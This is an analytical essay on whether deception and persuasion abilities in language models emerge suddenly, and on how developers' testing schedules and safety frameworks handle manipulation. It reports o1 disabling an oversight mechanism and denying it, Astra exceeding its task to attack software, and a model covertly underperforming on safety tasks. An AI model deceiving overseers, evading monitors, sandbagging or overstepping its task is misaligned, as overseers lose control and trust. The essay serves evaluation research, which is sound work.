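Scale is unlikely to explain the jump in deception from davinci-003 to ChatGPT. Kosinski lists both models at 175 billion parameters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of about 20 billion for GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which would make it much smaller than its predecessor. Keller and Eisenmann say it's still unclear whether size, memorization or post-training caused the jump.

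On the second-order tasks, by contrast, performance fell before it rose. An early GPT-3 model, davinci-001, scored 48%, about what guessing would give. ChatGPT scored 6% and 3%, and GPT-4 did better, especially when it reasoned first. ChatGPT seems to have learned the simple rule of pointing a burglar to the wrong room and applied it where it backfires. Someone who tested only ChatGPT and GPT-4 would see an ability appear from almost nothing and miss that ChatGPT's low scores were themselves a result of learning.

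ChatGPT's low scores are also good evidence that passing a false-belief task isn't enough for deception. It correctly predicted where a forewarned person would look in about 90% of cases, but it hardly ever used that prediction to choose what to do.

Hagendorff found correlations of 0.61 and 0.67 between first-order belief scores and first-order deception scores. With ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, and several of these models are closely related. The correlations therefore only weakly support the idea that deception depends on understanding false beliefs.

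### Able to deceive, but inclined to?

Hagendorff's burglar tasks give the model a reason to deceive, so they measure its ability to deceive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the prompt supplies both the goal and the facts about who knows what. A high score therefore isn't evidence that the model formed a deceptive aim of its own.

Hagendorff also ran a version without the burglar, in which someone only wants to look at the expensive item. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room 0.4% of the time in this version, compared with 98% when there was a theft to prevent. This version works a bit like a true-belief control, because it rules out a general habit of naming the wrong room. The result also fits Jones and Bergen's definition of strategic deception, since the model rarely misled the other person unless the prompt gave it a reason to.

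On the label task, however, GPT-4 misled the visitor 23% of the time and ChatGPT 36%. Hagendorff took these answers as a sign of slight misalignment, but they could also be mistakes. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts an output as deceptive only if it contradicts a truth available to the model and helps carry out the model's instructions. Putting the label on the wrong box doesn't help carry out any instructions here, so it wouldn't count as deceptive under that definition.

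When Hagendorff added an opening passage that invited the model to scheme against rivals, GPT-4's deception rates rose to 60% on the room task and 91% on the label task. The model was the same, so the passage changed its disposition. Post-training can instead hide an ability. ChatGPT tended to refuse the room task because it involved a crime, and Hagendorff had to word the prompt to avoid refusals. Otherwise, a model that had learned to refuse might have looked unable to deceive.

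Instructions matter just as much when the target is a real person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. GPT-4.5 passed as the human 73% of the time when told to adopt a humanlike persona. Without the persona instructions, it did so 36% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. Testing the model only without those instructions would have badly underestimated its ability to pass as human.

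ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple scripted rules, passed as human 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o did without a persona. Nobody thinks ELIZA has a theory of mind, so deceiving real people doesn't always require one.

There is some evidence that more capable models deceive better. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 study by Aidan O'Gara of a game called Hoodwinked, in which one player is secretly a killer and the others try to identify them. As the killer, GPT-4 avoided being identified more often than smaller models did. But the study compared only a few models, so it can't show whether the improvement was sudden.

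### A safety test of eleven small models

In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) propose testing theory of mind as part of a safety evaluation. They are worried about scheming, in which a model works covertly against its developers. They cite tests by Apollo Research, a group that evaluates models for deception. In those tests, OpenAI's o1 disabled an oversight mechanism and later denied knowing about it.

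The test covered eleven post-trained open models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI, with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. Each question had two options, A and B, and the score was the probability the model gave the right letter divided by the total probability it gave both letters. This score is continuous, and guessing gives 0.5. In one story, Lisa buys a herbal tea for her insomnia without knowing that it's toxic, and the model has to choose whether she will drink it or return it and report the company.

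Aoshima and Akiyama found that newer models and post-trained models were better at reading comprehension but not consistently better at false-belief tasks. The table gives the average scores of the five models they tested both before and after post-training.

| Model | Factual questions | Character unaware of a fact | Character misled by someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.54 → 0.58 | 0.46 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.43 |
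| Llama 3 8B | 0.56 → 0.85 | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.36 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.31 | 0.38 → 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.65 → 0.76 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.41 → 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.66 → 0.86 | 0.34 → 0.33 | 0.41 → 0.30 |

Aoshima and Akiyama report that average false-belief scores stayed below 0.6 in every model. Most of these scores are far below 0.5, which is roughly what guessing would give, so the models systematically preferred the wrong answer. They may have treated Lisa as if she knew what the reader knows, which is the mistake that three-year-olds make. Or they may have preferred the responsible option. In both of the false-belief examples printed in the paper, the wrong answer is to report a dangerous product, and post-training could well make a model favor that.

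A version of the story in which Lisa reads a warning would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one. Its "true-belief task" is a factual question, such as which room a stethoscope was in at the beginning, which checks reading comprehension but doesn't detect response bias.

The study also provides little evidence about scale. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are nearly the same size, so the differences between them come mostly from training. Mistral's newer versions improved on both kinds of false-belief question, while Meta's declined on both.

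Aoshima and Akiyama's results don't establish their conclusion that none of the models shows an ability to scheme. They asked only how the victim of a deception would behave, because they found no suitable questions about the deceiver. They also left out questions about what one person thinks another believes, because of problems with the data. The models had to answer without reasoning first and without the chat format their developers had trained them to use.

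The conclusion also assumes that scheming requires the kind of theory of mind that the test measures, but a model might switch off a monitor simply because a file on the computer describes the monitor as an obstacle to its task. The eleven models were probably too weak to scheme effectively, but the better evidence for this is that small models from 2023 and 2024 were poor at long tasks of any kind. The data do support a more cautious claim that Aoshima and Akiyama make in another passage, that we can't conclude that the models have the necessary abilities.

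### One message from each of 24 models

Persuasion experiments come much closer to a proper test of scale. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested short messages that 24 models wrote about ten US policies. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, and the researchers gave all the open models the same post-training. They then surveyed 25,982 American adults and compared agreement with the policy, on a 100-point scale, between people who had read one of the messages and people who had not.

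A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or

1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points

for every tenfold increase in parameters. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters therefore adds about as much as going from 70 to 700 billion.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared several curves, which gives better evidence of gradual growth than fitting a single line would. An S-shaped curve fit slightly better than the others. It implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion.

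The curve is nearly flat for the smallest models, which resembles the plots of emergent abilities, and there is a plausible explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 3 on whether its messages were readable, on topic and on the right side of the issue. Models that scored 2 or less persuaded nobody, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. So even a continuous outcome can depend on something like a threshold. A reader can't be half convinced by an argument about the wrong policy. The largest models already had full marks, which would explain why more parameters added so little. (This analysis was exploratory.)

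The experiment would probably have detected a large jump but not a small one. Each model wrote 30 messages, and the effects of a single model's messages had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. That makes each model's average uncertain by about 0.6 points, before counting the variation between readers. Averaging over messages and issues also smooths the curve, just as averaging over random seeds does. The average effect on a population grew gradually, but a particular argument might still have started to work suddenly.

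### More persuasive at the same size

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues moved from single messages to conversations. They had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models, whose training compute spanned more than four orders of magnitude. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

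| Models included | Change in persuasion per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | +1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | +1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Persuasiveness rose reliably with scale among models with the same post-training, but not among the developers' finished products. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are both thought to be considerably larger.

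It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was probably the same size. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same gain from scale would take about 160 times as much compute. A strict metric can't explain this abrupt rise over seven months, because persuasiveness was scored on a continuous measure. But the rise came between two releases rather than from scale, so a forecast based on compute would have missed it.

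Hackenburg and colleagues produced a similar gain themselves. They trained a reward model, which scores possible replies, on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. When they used it to select from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved people by about 9 points instead of about 6, matching the older GPT-4o. A small model can therefore become much more persuasive without any new pretraining.

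Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found differences between developers. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, they tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. The video lasted a minute at most, so the chatbots had more time. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

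Even here, the choice of metric changed a result. People answered on a five-point scale, and Chen and colleagues converted their answers into support or no support. On the minimum wage, Grok 4 was the least persuasive model on the full scale but slightly more persuasive than GPT-4.1 on the two-way version.

### Facts, speed and knowing the listener

If persuasion relied heavily on theory of mind, telling a model what a person believes should make it much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's starting opinion and their own explanation of it, and in some cases their age, gender and politics, but this increased persuasion by only 0.43 points. This suggests that persuasion doesn't rely heavily on theory of mind, although the models might already have picked up much of the same information from the conversation.

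Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than a basic instruction to be persuasive did. Across the eight strategies tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But Chen and colleagues found that the instruction to use facts and evidence made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

*Lies, damned lies, and language statistics*, the 2026 version of Jones and Bergen's review, finds models about as persuasive as untrained people. Newer results exceed that estimate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

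The models' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. A debater wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while a model wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. So persuading people better than experts do isn't good evidence that a model understands them better. The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

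Many of the claims in these conversations were false. In the 2025 experiments, the newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The falsehoods probably didn't make it more persuasive, because telling a model to make things up didn't have that effect. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people felt that their partner had lied (0.05). A model can therefore leave many people with false beliefs without planning to or keeping track of what any of them believes.

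## What each view implies for testing before deployment

A developer testing whether a new model can manipulate people has to decide what to measure, how often to test, and how early to take precautions. The right choices depend on why abilities seem to appear suddenly.

### If the metric creates the jump

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, models show signs of an ability before they can pass a test for it. A developer can find these signs by recording the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. On a false-belief test, the developer should plot the model's sensitivity to what a character knows (d) separately from its bias toward the object's starting place (b).

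More test items help when scores are close to zero. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 attempts with no successes. If each attempt is a ten-minute conversation with a volunteer, the test takes 50 hours, which a large company can easily manage. Small shifts in opinion are harder to measure because people's answers vary for many other reasons, and the large persuasion experiments needed tens of thousands of participants.

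The developer can then extrapolate from small models to the next large one. Giving small models hints worked well for forecasting math scores, but it's not obvious what a hint would be in a conversation with a stranger. Extrapolation also works only if the next model follows the same trend as the last few, but GPT-4o became much more persuasive in seven months at what was probably the same size. An easy precaution is to write down the expected score before each test. If the model beats the forecast by more than a margin chosen in advance, the developer runs a fuller set of tests and stops relying on the forecast.

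### If some jumps are real

In this case, a clean result on a smaller model gives little assurance about a larger one. It may not give much assurance even about a second model of the same size, since some abilities depend on the random seed. Each new model therefore needs its own tests, including at checkpoints during training.

Howe's small models give a rough idea of how many checkpoints that could take. The attention head he used as a warning sign formed about 15% of training before the ability did, so at least one of ten evenly spaced checkpoints would have caught it before the ability formed. The warning from training loss lasted only 50 steps, less than 1% of training, so catching it would have taken about 130 checkpoints.

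If the jumps are real, a developer also can't measure a safety margin as a distance between scores, because a model that scores zero might be one small change away from succeeding. The margin has to consist of precautions that the developer takes before any test proves them necessary.

OpenAI did something like this with a hacking ability. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. The speed of the announcement is not evidence that the ability grew suddenly, since people also discover a slowly growing ability on a particular day.

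Even a developer that mostly believes the metric account has a good reason to test each new model directly. Testing every model wastes some money if abilities turn out to grow smoothly, but if an ability jumps, a developer that relied on extrapolation may release a model with an ability that nobody has looked for.

### If the tests are invalid

If the tasks measure the wrong thing, adding items and using a smoother metric would only measure it more precisely, so better tasks have to come first. Open Philanthropy, a grant maker, has argued that evaluations of AI capabilities are not on track to play the role people expect of them. Many safety policies take effect only when a model reaches some level of ability, so they depend on tests that detect that level accurately.

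A better task for testing manipulation would have the model try to influence a person instead of predicting what a character will do. Google DeepMind (2026) ran experiments of this kind. The researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each participant to a control condition without AI or to one of two conditions with a model, which they steered more explicitly in one than in the other. Afterward they measured attitudes again, along with behavior. They scored how well the manipulation worked (efficacy) and how readily the model attempted it (propensity).

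An experiment like this avoids much of the dispute about theory of mind. If people change their beliefs and behavior after talking to a model, the developer has reason to worry, whether or not the model represented anyone's beliefs. False-belief tests could still be useful as an early sign, but only if researchers first show that the scores predict success at manipulation. The persuasion and deception experiments so far give only weak evidence that they do.

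Realistic tasks also miss whatever their designers didn't think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting some staff use a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and turned those failures into new tests.

Tests can also become too easy to be informative. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releasing a model partly by citing upper bounds on the risk it poses. A test can provide such a bound only while the model fails some of it, because a perfect score doesn't show how much more the model might be able to do.

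### Would anyone see a gradual rise coming?

When Schaeffer and colleagues published their "mirage" paper, their university presented it as reassuring. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) describes the fear that making a model bigger could produce an unpredictable and possibly malevolent system, and reports that Schaeffer thought people could perhaps stop worrying about this. He said artificial general intelligence might still have huge consequences, but "we should be able to see it coming".

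Even if sudden emergence is an artifact of metrics, developers can still be surprised by a model's abilities, because popular metrics can hide steady progress, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed. A developer that switches to a continuous metric also has to test often enough and know what level of an ability is harmful, because a smooth curve doesn't show where that level is.

Suppose a manipulation takes eight steps, such as working out what the target already believes and answering their first doubts. If all eight must go right and errors are independent, the overall success rate is the per-step rate raised to the eighth power. The table shows what a developer would see if it ran the whole manipulation 40 times.

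| Success per step | Success on the whole manipulation | Expected successes in 40 trials | Chance of no successes in 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2% | 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.7 | 6% | 2.3 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 6.7 | less than 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 17.2 | practically zero |

Now suppose that the developer considers an overall success rate above 10% unacceptable, and that the per-step rate starts at 70% and rises by two percentage points a month. Although this improvement is gradual, the model passes the 10% limit after two and a half months, when it gets 75% of steps right. If the developer tests every six months, it will measure an overall success rate of 20% at the next test, when the model has already been over the limit for more than three months.

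### What forty failures in a row can rule out

A score of zero is less reassuring than it looks. If the true success rate is q, the chance of 40 failures in a row is (1 − q)^40. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound,

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7%.

So a model that fails 40 times could still have a 7% success rate, which in this example means it gets 72% of the steps right.

Whether a 7% success rate is acceptable depends on how often people will use the model for manipulation. At that rate, someone who targets 10,000 people will succeed with about 700 of them. A test with 40 trials can detect a model that usually succeeds, but a cheap, automated scam may do harm at success rates far too low for such a test to detect.

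Scoring the steps separately gives much better warning. Forty trials of eight steps produce 320 results, enough to measure a per-step success rate of about 70% to within roughly five points. The developer could then tell that a model had improved from 60% to 70% per step, a change that would raise the expected number of complete successes in the 40 trials only from 0.7 to 2.3. To get a result for every step, the testers have to put the model back on track after each mistake.

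The average over the steps can be misleading, though. A model might get seven steps right 99% of the time and the eighth only 10% of the time. Its average is 88%, which would imply a success rate of about 36% if all steps were equally hard, but it succeeds only 9% of the time. If the next version raises the weak step to 90%, the average rises by only ten points, while the success rate rises to 84%. A developer should therefore watch the weakest step as well as the average.

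Step scores can also understate the danger. When a model's errors cluster in the same trials, as GPT-4's did on FANToM, it completes the whole task more often than multiplying its step scores would predict. A real manipulator can sometimes recover from a mistake, too.

Whole-task success is still the better measure of harm, because a scam that fails at the last step usually gets no money. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, recommends simulating large parts of a threat from beginning to end to estimate more directly how much a model would help an attacker. In its example, novices attempt a sequence of steps with and without the model, and the testers compare how often they complete it. The same comparison would make sense for manipulation, because the risk depends on how much more harm people can do with the model than without it.

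### Which frameworks cover manipulation

The major developers publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's framework included persuasion until April 2025, when the company dropped the category although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates instead on biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

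Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI has been rewriting this framework since Astra's cyber results. In November, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's report on its safety tests, still assigned levels in the same three areas. The assessment, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doesn't include persuasion.

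But OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with influence operations than testing a model beforehand.

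The case for relying on monitoring instead of laboratory tests is partly right, because a campaign to manipulate voters depends on who runs it and how many accounts they have, and a laboratory test captures neither. But monitoring can detect harm only once people are using the model, so a developer can't use it to learn in advance whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last. Monitoring would also be little use against a persuasive conversation that looks like an ordinary discussion of politics.

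Anthropic also covers manipulation in its document for regulators but sets no threshold for it in its voluntary policy. The voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research, but none for persuasion or manipulation. The Frontier Compliance Framework, which is for regulators, covers harmful manipulation and has a tiered system for evaluating abilities, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*.

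Google added manipulation to its main framework in September 2025. A representative told Axios at the time that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts, enough to cause severe additional harm. Google calls this level exploratory too. An advantage of the definition is that it concerns effects on people, so a model can't reach the level just by passing false-belief tests. However, it gives no figure for how large a change counts as substantial.

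The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is probably one reason these documents cover manipulation. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for frameworks under the Code, and harmful manipulation is one of the template's four main risk categories. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies that sign the Code agree to base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. The Code lets each company choose its own test points and safety margin.

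The companies' definitions give more attention to deception of the developer than to manipulation of the public. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control run from a model that deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios to one that monitoring can't reliably catch. Google has a level for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the company can't rule out their undermining human control. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems includes a moderate capacity for "subterfuge". These definitions address the worry about scheming, but a company could apply them all strictly and still not notice that its chatbot had become much better at changing people's minds.

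### What triggers a test

Google assesses each new frontier model for critical abilities before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. People who think sudden jumps in ability are real would recommend this. After a round of post-training on the same model, Google first checks whether anything important has changed. It looks at the model's origin, size and performance on general benchmarks, and may also run lightweight versions of its tests for dangerous abilities.

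The check is reasonable for abilities that improve along with general performance, but persuasion sometimes improves separately. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model much more persuasive just by selecting among its replies, and there is no reason to expect this to make a model better at science questions. If Google ran only the general benchmarks, it could miss a similar change in one of its models. A short persuasion test after every round of post-training would help detect it.

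OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. The company now evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the next. Testing before employees get access is sensible if an ability can appear during training, because a model could manipulate people inside the company before any outsider uses it. But OpenAI prefers monitoring for manipulation by outside users, so this schedule may include little testing for it.

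Anthropic's current policy relies on risk reports covering all its deployed models, with an update between reports when an individual model warrants one. The policy describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make for a model's safety, but it doesn't specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, on the grounds that AI is changing too quickly. This approach is more flexible than requiring a fixed score, but it leaves more room for a weak test to pass as strong evidence.

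### How much margin is enough?

Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to catch models that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or lower the alert threshold. OpenAI promises appropriate safety margins and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. Neither company gives the margin as a number.

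Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of scale that counts better algorithms as well as more operations. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy updates page that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, a judgment that depends on the view that abilities don't emerge suddenly. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

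Even if that view is right, a sixfold buffer would require a strict limit, as in the example of the eight-step manipulation. Suppose the model's loss on each step (the negative logarithm of its success rate) halves with every tenfold increase in effective compute. A sixfold increase then multiplies the loss by about 0.58. To stay below a 10% success rate on the whole manipulation after that increase, the model must succeed no more than 2% of the time before it, which means getting each step right about 61% of the time.

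A test that scored the steps could enforce this margin, but one with 40 whole-task trials couldn't, because a model with a 2% success rate has almost an even chance of failing all 40. If the ability might jump, this kind of calculation isn't safe, because it depends on the loss continuing to fall at the same rate.

In the same update, Anthropic also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because too short a deadline leads to rushed tests, which may fail to draw out what a model can do. But in the example where the per-step rate rises by two points a month, a test after three months would have found the model just over the limit, at 11%.

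A fixed margin also runs out sooner when progress is faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index of general capabilities started rising about 90% faster in April 2024. At that rate, a margin that used to last a year lasts a little over six months. The index doesn't measure manipulation, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly social abilities are improving.

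### How one partly social task was scored in 2026

Published results for dangerous abilities still often consist of a single success rate. *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, a Financial Express news report on the system card for GPT-6 Astra, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute put models in simulated computer environments to see whether they would go beyond their assigned task and attack other people's software. The attack was partly social, because Astra sometimes created fake identities and dealt with simulated developers.

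GPT-5.5 never completed the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in 6.3% of runs, and Astra did so in 29.2%. The ability may have emerged less suddenly than it appears from these scores, because GPT-5.5 took a smaller set of tests. A model with Sol's success rate could plausibly fail 40 times in a row, so GPT-5.5's zero is poor evidence that it lacked the ability unless it was tested many more than 40 times.

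The last increase is too big to dismiss as easily, but it could still come from steady improvement. If the attack took eight equally hard steps, the success rate per step would have risen from about 71% to 86%. Eight is only an assumption, and a record of how far each run got would be much more informative.

The score also combines ability with willingness. When the testers stated that anything not listed was off limits, Astra attacked much less often, although it was presumably just as capable. Finding an upper bound on what the model could do would require a version that asked it to carry out the attack. The original version is better for finding out what it does without being asked. Google DeepMind avoids this problem by measuring efficacy and propensity separately.

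### Compute and pretraining loss as triggers

Regulators often use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. It is easy to define, and developers know it before training ends. California's law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But compute is a poor trigger when much of the progress comes from better algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that most of the progress in recent years has come from them. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far less.

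One argument for using pretraining loss instead is that Du and colleagues found that several abilities appeared at a particular loss whatever the model's size. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use it as a shared measure for safety standards. Zvi welcomed the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but objected that the measure leaves out post-training and that scores from different model families are hard to compare.

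Kaplan's figures support the first objection. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported them in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The index in the table is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's measure of general capabilities.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

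The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. The difference comes mainly from reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. A limit based on loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Du and colleagues' threshold may still hold for models that have had only pretraining, but developers can't use it to decide when a finished product needs testing.

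Kaplan recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including capability benchmarks run after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and audits by outsiders who work inside the company. For manipulation, the equivalent would be to retest the model after any training that could change how it talks to people, even if that training used little compute.

Even a well-timed test measures only what the testers manage to draw out of a model. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt as a lower bound on what people will later get the model to do, which is the right way to read a low score. No metric helps if a model covertly does worse than it can. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that OpenAI found one of its models doing this on some safety research tasks, though without evidence of a strategic motive.
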